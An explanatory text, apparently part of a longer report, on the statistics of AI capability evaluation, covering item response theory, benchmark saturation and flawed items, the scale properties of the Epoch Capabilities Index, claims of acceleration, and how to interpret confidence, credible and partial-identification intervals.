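A model's ability minus an item's difficulty is the model's chance of success on that item, expressed in logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2, and 98% is about 3.9.

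The *information* in an answer measures how much it narrows down the ability. It equals the square of the slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the answer. In this version of IRT both the slope and the variance are $P(1-P)$, so

$$I = \frac{[P(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = P(1-P)$$

The maximum is 1/4, at a success rate of 50%. Stanford University's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design, uses the example of asking a frontier model for 1 + 1, which reveals almost nothing because everyone already knew what it would answer. If the luck on different items is independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

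$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)}}$$

Fifty items at a 50% success rate carry 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of information, so the standard error is 1/√12.5, or about 0.28 logits. At a 98% success rate, fifty items carry 0.98 units, and the standard error is about 1.0 logits.

| Success rate on every item | Information per item | Standard error with 50 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.28 |
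|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.28 logits | 50 |
| 80% (or 20%) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 78 |
| 90% (or 10%) | 0.09 | 0.47 | 139 |
| 95% (or 5%) | 0.048 | 0.65 | 263 |
| 98% (or 2%) | 0.020 | 1.0 | 638 |
| 99% (or 1%) | 0.010 | 1.4 | 1,263 |

The error of the ability estimate grows towards the extremes, even though the error of the pass rate shrinks. With 50 items, the error of the pass rate is 7 percentage points at a 50% success rate and only 2 points at 98%. Near the ceiling, the score is very stable but hardly responds to ability, so a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in the ability estimate. One extra logit of ability raises the expected score from 25 to about 37 correct answers in the middle of the range, but only from 49 to 49.6 at the top.

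Higher discrimination makes an item more informative only for abilities near the item's difficulty. Doubling the discrimination $a$ quadruples an item's information where the model has a 50% chance of passing. But at an ability two logits above the item's difficulty, the sharper item gives about 0.07 units of information and the ordinary one about 0.10, because the model is almost certain to pass the sharper item.

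### Floor and ceiling

When a model gets every item right, the best-fitting ability is infinite and the formula for the standard error gives no finite value. The evaluator can still find a lower limit, as with the runs of failures in the previous section. If a model passes all 50 equally difficult items, any success rate below 94.2% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the model's ability is therefore at least 2.8 logits above the items' difficulty. A perfect score sets no upper limit, because a model 5 logits above the items would get one in 71% of sittings, and a model 10 logits above them would almost always get one.

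A perfect score can therefore show that a model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure, but little about how far it exceeds that level or which of two models with perfect scores is stronger. The evaluation nonprofit METR faces a similar limit with its timed tasks, as a later section explains. A perfect score may still be enough evidence if the question is only whether a model can do what the test contains.

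At the floor, 50 failures out of 50 show only that a model is at least 2.8 logits below the items' difficulty. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model can improve a lot without its score changing. Suppose each new release gains 2 logits and the first starts 8 logits below the items. The expected number of passes out of 50 would be 0.02, 0.12, 0.9, 6 and 25. Somebody watching the scores would see little or no change for two or three releases and then an apparent leap, although ability grew by 2 logits each time. Easier items would have shown the growth earlier. The next section discusses whether equal numbers of logits are equal amounts of ability.

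### How many benchmarks are saturated

A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer distinguishes the best models and their scores are close to the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark *stagnated* rather than saturated if the best models have similar scores well below the maximum, since a new kind of model could still pull ahead.

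Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The saturation measure is close to 1 when the five scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had values of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those had values of at least 0.9.

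The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If its best model scores 90% and its fifth-best 85%, the index is 0.77, which is classed as high saturation. With all 500 questions counted, the index would be 0.003, which is in the lowest category. When they recalculated the index with the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

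The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it measures how closely models' scores are bunched and can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Five models stuck at 30% would get the same high value as five models at 97% if their scores were equally close together relative to their standard errors.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly as a result of the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, far too few to conclude that it doesn't help.

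### Flawed items and false ceilings

If some items reject correct answers, a benchmark's real ceiling is below 100%, and the best models reach it first. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a case. The best score on the benchmark's 500 programming tasks had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or flaws in the tasks explained the slow rise. It selected 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one.

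They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the automatic tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description didn't include. One of these descriptions covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three.

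Models pass some of the 82 flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, which suggests that the notes were in its training data. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of task descriptions from memory. A model that passed none of the flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, and a score of 80% would mean that it had solved 96% of the sound ones. If it had passed 31 flawed tasks from memory, the same score would mean that it had solved only 88% of the sound ones. The score can't distinguish these cases, so near the top it partly measures what was in the model's training data.

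OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so 82 is a minimum. Overly lenient tests are more likely to be among the tasks that models pass, which OpenAI didn't audit.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 70%, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks can be passed because their tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers in the audit judged 34.1% of all tasks broken, including 9.4% whose main problem was lenient tests. A model that passed all of those 9.4% and every sound task would still score only about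 75%. The top model must therefore have passed some tasks with other flaws by luck, memory or a good guess at unstated requirements, unless the engineers judged too many tasks broken.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organization Epoch AI, also contained errors, even though the problems were written specially for it and checked by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. On Tier 4, the hardest level, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

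Before the errors in FrontierMath were known, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much of the benchmark models could solve given many attempts. Over 32 runs, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. All the models together had solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that they would stay below 70% even with unlimited attempts. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician could have solved only about 67%, so the errors probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

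Errors like these mainly hurt strong models, since a weak model would have failed the problem anyway. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that two problems were repaired in January 2026. On one, the grader had been wrong, and regrading gave credit only to GPT-5 Pro and versions of GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty problem statement. Epoch retried the corrected version only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Flawed items can thus compress scores at the top of the scale without changing the order of the models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the June correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings largely unchanged.

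### What adaptive testing can repair

If items far from a model's level are nearly worthless, an evaluator can stop asking them. *Adaptive testing* chooses each item in the light of the answers so far:

1. Pick the unused item that carries the most information at the current estimate of the model's ability.
2. Ask it and mark the answer.
3. Update the estimate.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough, and otherwise return to the first step.

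A strong model quickly moves on to hard items and a weak one to easy items, but their results are still comparable because IRT accounts for difficulty. The Stanford chapter cites work by Truong, Tu and colleagues in which just 50 questions per benchmark supported decisions about as accurate as those from a full evaluation. But in the one-parameter version of IRT, no item provides more than 0.25 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 logits, one of the chapter's stopping rules, takes at least 45 items.

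Adaptive testing only works if the pool contains items near the model's level. If the hardest item is 4 logits below the model's ability, it provides 0.018 units of information, and 45 such items give a standard error of about 1.1 logits. Adaptive testing also can't remove an error that affects every item, such as one caused by a shared style of wording or an unhelpful harness, so it would reach the same wrong estimate with fewer questions.

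The procedure tends to avoid some flawed items but may select others. The evaluator must first estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from other models' answers. If strong models fail an item as often as weak ones, its estimated discrimination will be low, and the procedure will tend to avoid it. But an item that every model fails because its answer key is wrong looks the same in the data as an extremely hard one. The procedure may then select it for the strongest models and lower their ability estimates when their correct answers are marked wrong. Somebody has to read the item to find the mistake, as OpenAI's engineers did.

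New items at the top of the difficulty range are also the hardest to calibrate. If every existing model has failed an item, the results set a lower limit on its difficulty but don't show how far above that limit it is. An evaluator who writes harder tasks for the next generation of models can't place them on the difficulty scale until some model starts to pass them.

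## Whether scores show order, distance or ratio

A model that gains 2 logits with each release has not necessarily gained the same amount of ability each time. That follows only if equal differences in logits represent equal differences in ability, which a correct ranking of the models doesn't show.

### Three kinds of scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how people can change the numbers without losing information. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same classification to AI.

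| Scale | Changes that keep the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | $x \to ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | $x \to ax$, with $a > 0$ | Length |

A claim is *meaningful* on a scale only if it stays true under every change the scale allows. Suppose models A, B and C score 1, 2 and 4.

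| Change | A | B | C | Gap B–C ÷ gap A–B | C ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiply by 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Square | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinal scale is enough to support "C is above B", because squaring positive scores or adding 10 to each keeps them in the same order. "The gap doubled" needs at least an interval scale, because squaring the scores makes it false. "C is twice as able as B" needs a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the quantity, because adding 10 to each score makes the claim false.

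The same numbers can form different kinds of scale for different quantities. Forty correct answers are twice as many as twenty, so a test score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) points out that it isn't a ratio scale for the ability behind that number. For example, a pupil who gets 6 marks out of 10 isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4.

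Perrier gives a capability score from item response theory as an example of an interval scale because its zero is arbitrary. An arbitrary zero rules out saying that one system is "twice as able" as another, but it doesn't ensure that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services adjusted for capability, notes that the arbitrary zero and unit of its capability scale don't affect the index. The index is therefore meaningful if capability is on an interval scale, but this doesn't show that it is.

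### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets distances

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for general capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which uses the IRT formula from the previous section with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

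$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from that formula, called the logistic curve, $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Collect the benchmark scores, and keep the models that have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.
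2. Assume that every score follows the formula, apart from some noise.
3. Estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores.
4. Choose a zero and a unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The fourth step is necessary because the scores determine neither choice. The predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every $C$ and $D$, or if every $C$ and $D$ is doubled and every slope is halved. If Epoch had set the two models to 10 and 30, GPT-5's number would be three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instead of 15% higher. "Twice as able" therefore has no meaning on this index, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* also says that a single ECI value means nothing by itself.

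Because some models are tested on more than one benchmark, Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, B scores 88.1% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and C scores 88.1% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B, so C is 4 units above A.

These distances depend on $\sigma$, the *link function*, which converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score. Suppose all three models instead took one benchmark with a slope of 1 and scored 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%.

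| Link function | Gap from 50% to 88.1% | Gap from 88.1% to 98.2% | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal (probit) | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Straight line between 0 and 100% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The rows have different units, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The models are evenly spaced under the logistic link. Under the normal link, which is based on the bell curve, the upper gap is about a fifth smaller than the lower one. Changing the zero and unit cannot turn one row into another, so whether the gaps are equal depends on which link the evaluator chooses.

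The data may not show which link is right. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line to their data. Lewis reports that the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, a negligible difference.

The choice of link matters less for the real index than for a single benchmark, because most models have a mid-range score on some test. For example, model A might score 50% and model B 88.1% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 50% and model C 88.1% on a hard one. If the two benchmarks have equal slopes, the ability gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C under any of the three links.

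But Epoch has to estimate the slopes from models tested on both benchmarks, and a model with a middling score on the hard one is often near the ceiling of the easy one. Suppose two models score 88.1% and 98.2% on the easy benchmark, and 26.9% and 73.1% on the hard one. The slopes are equal under the logistic link, but under the normal link the hard benchmark is about a third steeper, so every distance measured on it shrinks by about a quarter.

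Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so changing the link would mostly affect small gaps between particular models. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched.

Even a perfect fit would leave the distances open. Define a new capability $C^* = e^C$ and a new difficulty $D^* = e^D$. The formula becomes

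$$\text{score} = \frac{(C^*)^\alpha}{(C^*)^\alpha + (D^*)^\alpha}$$

and predicts exactly the same scores. Four models at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. If they came out a year apart, progress was steady on the old scale and exponential on the new one, and no benchmark result could show which description is right.

### The dispute over equal units

Some psychometricians, working in the tradition of Georg Rasch, think that logits have equal units under strict conditions. Rasch's model gives every item the same slope, so a test-taker one logit above another has 2.7 times the other's odds of success on every item, whether easy or hard.

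*Conjoint measurement*, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out in 1964, can be used to derive distances from comparisons of order. Suppose model A passes a hard item as often as model B passes a medium one, and B passes the hard item as often as model C passes the medium one. If ability and difficulty combine by addition, the gap in ability between A and B equals the gap in difficulty between the two items. The gap between B and C equals that same difficulty gap, so the two ability gaps are equal.

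The argument uses only the fact that certain success rates match, not a link function. But it works only if different items give consistent answers. If another pair of items made up for the gap between A and B but not for the gap between B and C, no set of distances would fit. Rasch modellers read a good fit to their model as evidence that the results have this consistency. If the fit is poor, they don't count the results as measurement, so they delete or change items until the fit improves, as *Educational assessment without numbers* (Scharaschkin, 2024) describes.

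This defence doesn't work for the ECI, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's examples are WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. One extra ECI point multiplies the odds by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is harder also depends on the model. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, but one at 150 should score 59% and 72%. If ability and difficulty were additive, the same benchmark would be easier for every model.

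The psychologist Joel Michell objects to the whole approach. He argues that it is an empirical hypothesis that an ability has equal units, and that psychometricians usually assume this without testing it. He uses the term "psychometricians' fallacy" for concluding that an ability is a quantity because people can be ranked by it.

Researchers have used conjoint measurement on pupils' exam answers to test the hypothesis that the ability being tested is a quantity. Scharaschkin reports that Domingue found this highly implausible for reading proficiency, based on one well-known reading test. Scharaschkin's own check of a school-leavers' physics test also went against the hypothesis, but a similar economics test was approximately consistent with it. These results support Michell's claim that the hypothesis needs testing, and they show that a test can pass. All the test-takers were human, so the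 results don't show whether AI benchmarks would pass.

Deleting items that don't fit the Rasch model weakens the evidence that the ability has equal units. As Lewis points out, if an evaluator chooses benchmarks because they fit the model, the good fit can't also count as proof of equal units. The evaluator would need fresh evidence for that.

Lewis also describes a paradox raised by Michell. If every item discriminated perfectly, models above its difficulty would always pass it and models below would always fail. The results would rank the models without error, but there would be no intermediate success rates to show the distances between them. In the Rasch model, then, the distances come from the randomness in the answers, so a more discriminating test would provide less information about them.

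A Rasch modeller can reply that the randomness is informative, because a model that passes an item 70% of the time may be closer to its limit than one that passes it 95% of the time. This is plausible if the randomness reflects ability, but less so if it comes from an unreliable grader or an odd choice of words.

*Mokken scaling* avoids the dispute by not trying to measure distances. It doesn't assume that all items have the same curve, only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. An evaluator can then use many different kinds of items, but learns only the order of the test-takers, because any increasing transformation of their abilities would fit equally well.

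### From answering questions to the ability itself

Lewis argues that even if somebody built a set of AI benchmarks that met all the Rasch conditions, its equal units would measure how well a model answers the questions, whereas people want to know how good it is at mathematics or programming. Running speed, for example, has equal units and a true zero, and faster footballers tend to be better, but that doesn't make football ability proportional to speed.

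Let $x$ be a model's position on the perfect scale and $f(x)$ its true ability. If $f$ always rises, the order of the $x$ values is also the order of the abilities. Equal steps in $x$ are equal steps in ability only if $f$ is a straight line, and the answers to the questions contain no information about the shape of $f$. If two models with the same $x$ can differ in ability, a model with a higher $x$ is only probably more able.

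One objection is that there may be no $f(x)$ to find. If "ability" means what a model can do across a range of tasks, success on a representative sample of those tasks already measures it. Lewis answers that we recognize some definitions as bad, such as defining musicianship by how fast someone plays.

The objection is partly right, but it supports equal units only for a particular pool of tasks. A pool with more programming and less vision could give different distances, and there is no agreed list of the tasks that make up general capability. So an evaluator can't determine the true distances from the index, even if they exist.

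This part of Lewis's argument shows that nobody has established a linear relation between test performance and ability. His stronger claim, that the relation is far from linear, rests on judgments about particular cases. One case uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more ability than all the AI research before it. This is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of ability, but it isn't evidence against the ECI, on which the same update is a modest step.

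The time horizon has a true zero, so the example also shows that a ratio scale for one quantity needn't be a ratio scale for ability. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) proposes another ratio scale, whose units don't depend on who takes the test. In his test, models continue a sequence. He measures an item's difficulty in bits, by adding the length of the shortest description he can find of the pattern to the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry out that description.

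Each extra bit doubles the search that a general solving method might need. A 100-bit item is therefore twice as difficult as a 50-bit item in bits, but it needs $2^{50}$ (about a thousand trillion) times as much search. "Twice as able" therefore means different things depending on whether one counts bits or search. The abilities he estimated for twelve models had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the ECI, which is evidence that the two scales roughly agree about order, but a rank correlation does not measure whether they agree about distance.

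### Claims of acceleration

Epoch makes a qualified claim that the ECI has equal units. In its FAQ, Epoch describes the index as linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. For instance, when Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch still takes a steeper trend in the index to indicate faster progress.

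People's impressions don't clearly support this. In a passage Lewis quotes, Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress less noticeable, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis thinks the distances are simply products of the model's assumptions. Impressions can't settle the question because they have no fixed unit either.

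Ho and colleagues found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, on the scale they used at the time. But when they ran their method on simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. All but the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best explanation was a split between ordinary models and *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast.

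For the time horizon, any conclusion about whether progress sped up in 2024 depends on the choice of scale. Epoch first took the logarithm of the horizon, to make its growth roughly a straight line. On that scale, a horizon that doubles every seven months shows steady progress, and progress accelerates only if the doubling time shortens. Measured in minutes, the same doubling is an acceleration. Neither METR's data nor Epoch's can show which scale is linear in ability.

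A sudden change in the rate of improvement is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Rescaling the scores can easily turn a straight trend into a smooth curve, but removing a sharp break would require a scale that bends sharply at exactly the level models had reached in 2024. However, Epoch hasn't established that the break was sharp, since several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well.

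Lewis suggests that the scale might bend there because many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models are good at. He found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. A steeper slope alone shouldn't create a false acceleration, because the formula then converts the same rise in score into fewer points of capability. But if the new benchmarks test a different mix of skills, the index now partly measures something different, and the newest models happen to be strongest at it. The section on time horizons covers his similar argument about METR's tasks.

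If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon may agree because they share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He admits his evidence is far from conclusive, since the benchmarks could have become steeper while the ECI still correctly measured a real acceleration.

WeirdML's results don't show which of the two accounts is right. Lewis treats their steady trend as evidence for his. Epoch suggests that training hasn't focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. On either account, progress may not have sped up equally on all kinds of task. Epoch makes the same point about its other three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically,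 and developers can easily train models to do better at them.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that scores on programming and mathematics tests rose faster after reasoning models arrived, on the scales that Epoch chose. To tell whether general capability accelerated, and by what factor, we would need a scale with equal units, which nobody has established. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering can't show which field progressed faster either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method puts each of them on the same scale as the general index, so similar rates of improvement are a result of the scaling.

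### What order alone still supports

An evaluator who trusts only the order of the scores can still say that one model is better than another, that a new model is the best so far, or that it has passed some reference model. But the order doesn't show how fast models are improving, and neither does the number of new records. Lewis points out that a company that releases a hundred small updates in six months will set far more records than one that releases the same final model in a single step.

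An evaluator can compare models that score the same by their release date, price or training computation. If an open model matches a proprietary one that came out eight months earlier, the lag is eight months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The same is true if a model matches an older one at a tenth of the price or with a tenth of the training computation. Months, dollars and computing operations have equal units and a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful. These comparisons don't measure how much more able a model becomes when its developer uses the savings to make it bigger.

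Even the order depends on how the evaluator combines different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In their method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count it nearly twice and could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

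Scharaschkin recommends a *partial order* for such cases in education, in which one pupil ranks above another only if the evidence clearly favours the first. Some pairs remain unranked because their strengths differ in kind. Under the same rule, an AI model that scores at least as high as another on every benchmark, and higher on some, ranks above it however the benchmarks are weighted. If one model leads in coding and the other in vision, the evaluator can report both results and leave the pair unranked, or choose weights for a particular use and justify them.

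## How to read a result that is an interval

Evaluators often report a range instead of a single number, and overlapping ranges can leave a pair of models unranked. What the overlap means depends on how the evaluator arrived at the ranges. "From 55% to 75%" could be any of these:

| Kind of range | What someone who reports it is claiming | Effect of more runs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The method behind this range captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95% | Shrinks towards a point |
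| Credible interval | Given the data, a statistical model and a starting belief, the true value is in this range with a stated probability | Shrinks towards a point if the data can settle the question |
| Identification bound | The data and the stated assumptions rule out everything outside this range | The ends become more certain, but the gap between them stays |
| Range across analysts' choices | These particular ways of doing the analysis gave results from here to there | Each result becomes steadier, but they don't converge |

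### Confidence and credible intervals

If evaluators repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) stress that the 95% describes the method and can't be read as the probability that any one interval contains the true value.

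"The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals" uses the example of a lost submarine that is 10 metres long, has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, and releases two bubbles from random points along its length. Half the time the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the stretch between them is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position. But if the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they can't have come from the same side, so the interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they surface half a metre apart, an interval that short contains the hatch only about 5% of the time.

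So it is wrong to say that a particular 50% interval has a 50% chance of containing the true value. Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* notes that researchers often find this hard to accept. A narrow interval also doesn't always mean precise knowledge. Bubbles 9 metres apart leave only a metre of possible positions for the hatch, while bubbles half a metre apart give a much narrower interval but leave 9.5 metres. The values inside an interval aren't always more likely than those outside, since all positions within those 9.5 metres are equally likely given the bubbles.

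People want to know how likely it is that a model's true success rate lies within a given range, and a *credible interval* gives that probability. The evaluator starts with a belief about which success rates are plausible, updates it with the results, and reports a range that contains, say, 95% of the updated probability. The range therefore depends on the starting belief as well as the results.

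| Method | 95% range |
|---|---|
| Average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 71% to 109% |
| Wilson confidence interval | 60% to 98% |
| Credible interval, starting with all success rates equally plausible | 59% to 98% |
| Credible interval, starting with a belief worth five earlier runs with one success | 42% to 87% |

The standard formula can give an interval that includes impossible success rates, below 0% or above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including only the possible success rates that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, with the standard error calculated separately for each rate. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend intervals such as the Wilson interval or a credible interval that treats all success rates as equally likely before the test.

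Those two intervals are almost the same here, although they mean different things. A published commentary on the paper by Morey and colleagues, also titled *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, warns that the distinction may sometimes make no practical difference. That seems right for a success rate measured over many runs, where reading a Wilson interval as a credible one does little harm. The table shows that with ten runs, a different starting belief can move the lower end of a credible interval by 17 points, so an evaluator who reports one needs to report the starting belief too.

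### What more runs can't settle

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on one task. The model clearly succeeds in 55 runs and clearly fails in 25. In the other 20, the logs are incomplete, and reviewers disagree about whether the model solved the task or copied a leaked answer. The success rate among these runs is therefore between 55%, if all 20 were failures, and 75%, if all 20 were successes.

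Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains the general method, which economists call *partial identification*. It separates what an analyst doesn't know because the sample is small from what the analyst still wouldn't know with an infinite sample. Here the overall success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.80 \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{clear}) + 0.20 \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{disputed})$$

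Among the 80 clear runs, the success rate is 68.75% (55/80). The rate among the disputed runs could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the rate across all 100 runs is between 55% and 75%. The width of this range always equals the share of disputed runs. If the evaluator does 10,000 more runs and the logs are incomplete in a fifth of them, the range will still be 20 percentage points wide.

An evaluator could drop the disputed runs and report a single number, 68.75%. This assumes that the disputed runs succeeded as often as the clear ones. Manski considers this kind of assumption rarely credible unless the data are missing at random. Incomplete logs may come mostly from long and messy runs, which could have a very different success rate.

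A weaker assumption narrows the range less but is easier to defend. If the evaluator assumes only that disputed runs succeeded no more often than clear ones, the range becomes 55% to 68.75%. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but people have less reason to believe those conclusions. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

Combining several sources can also narrow the range. In Manski's example, patients of three clinicians have survival rates somewhere between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Evaluators could combine results from several testing teams in the same way, but only if the model's success rate is the same for all of them. This is doubtful when the teams use different harnesses.

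So far the range describes only the 100 runs the evaluator made. To describe the model's success rate over future runs, the evaluator has to account for sampling error at both ends. The share of clear successes is 55% with a standard error of 5.0 points, and the share of runs that are not clear failures is 75% with a standard error of 4.3 points. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the lower end and adding 1.96 to the upper end gives a range of 45% to 83%. The table shows the results for larger samples with the same shares of successes, failures and disputed runs.

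| Runs | Bound plus sampling error | Usual 95% interval with disputed runs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% to 83.5% | 58.6% to 78.9% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% to 77.7% | 65.5% to 72.0% |
| 10,000 | 54.0% to 75.8% | 67.7% to 69.8% |
| No limit | 55% to 75% | 68.75% |

The intervals in the right-hand column look more precise as the number of runs grows, but if the disputed runs were all failures, the true rate is 55%, and the interval at 10,000 runs misses it by almost 13 points. Only better evidence about the disputed runs would narrow the range in the middle column. If the evaluator recovered half of the missing logs and found six successes and four failures, the range for the original 100 runs would shrink from 55–75% to 61–71%.

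A credible interval has the same problem. If the evaluator initially considers every success rate among the disputed runs equally plausible, a 95% credible interval for the overall rate will still run from about 55.5% to 74.5%, even after unlimited runs. Where the interval falls within the bound depends entirely on that starting belief.

Critics often object that such bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar approach for surveys in the 1950s, later came to this view. Manski replies that if the range is wide, the data don't support a stronger conclusion, and researchers should admit it. Whether a range is useful also depends on the question. In the example, the range from 1,000 runs shows that the model succeeds more than half the time, but no number of runs would show whether it succeeds more than 60% of the time.

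### Ranges across analysts' choices

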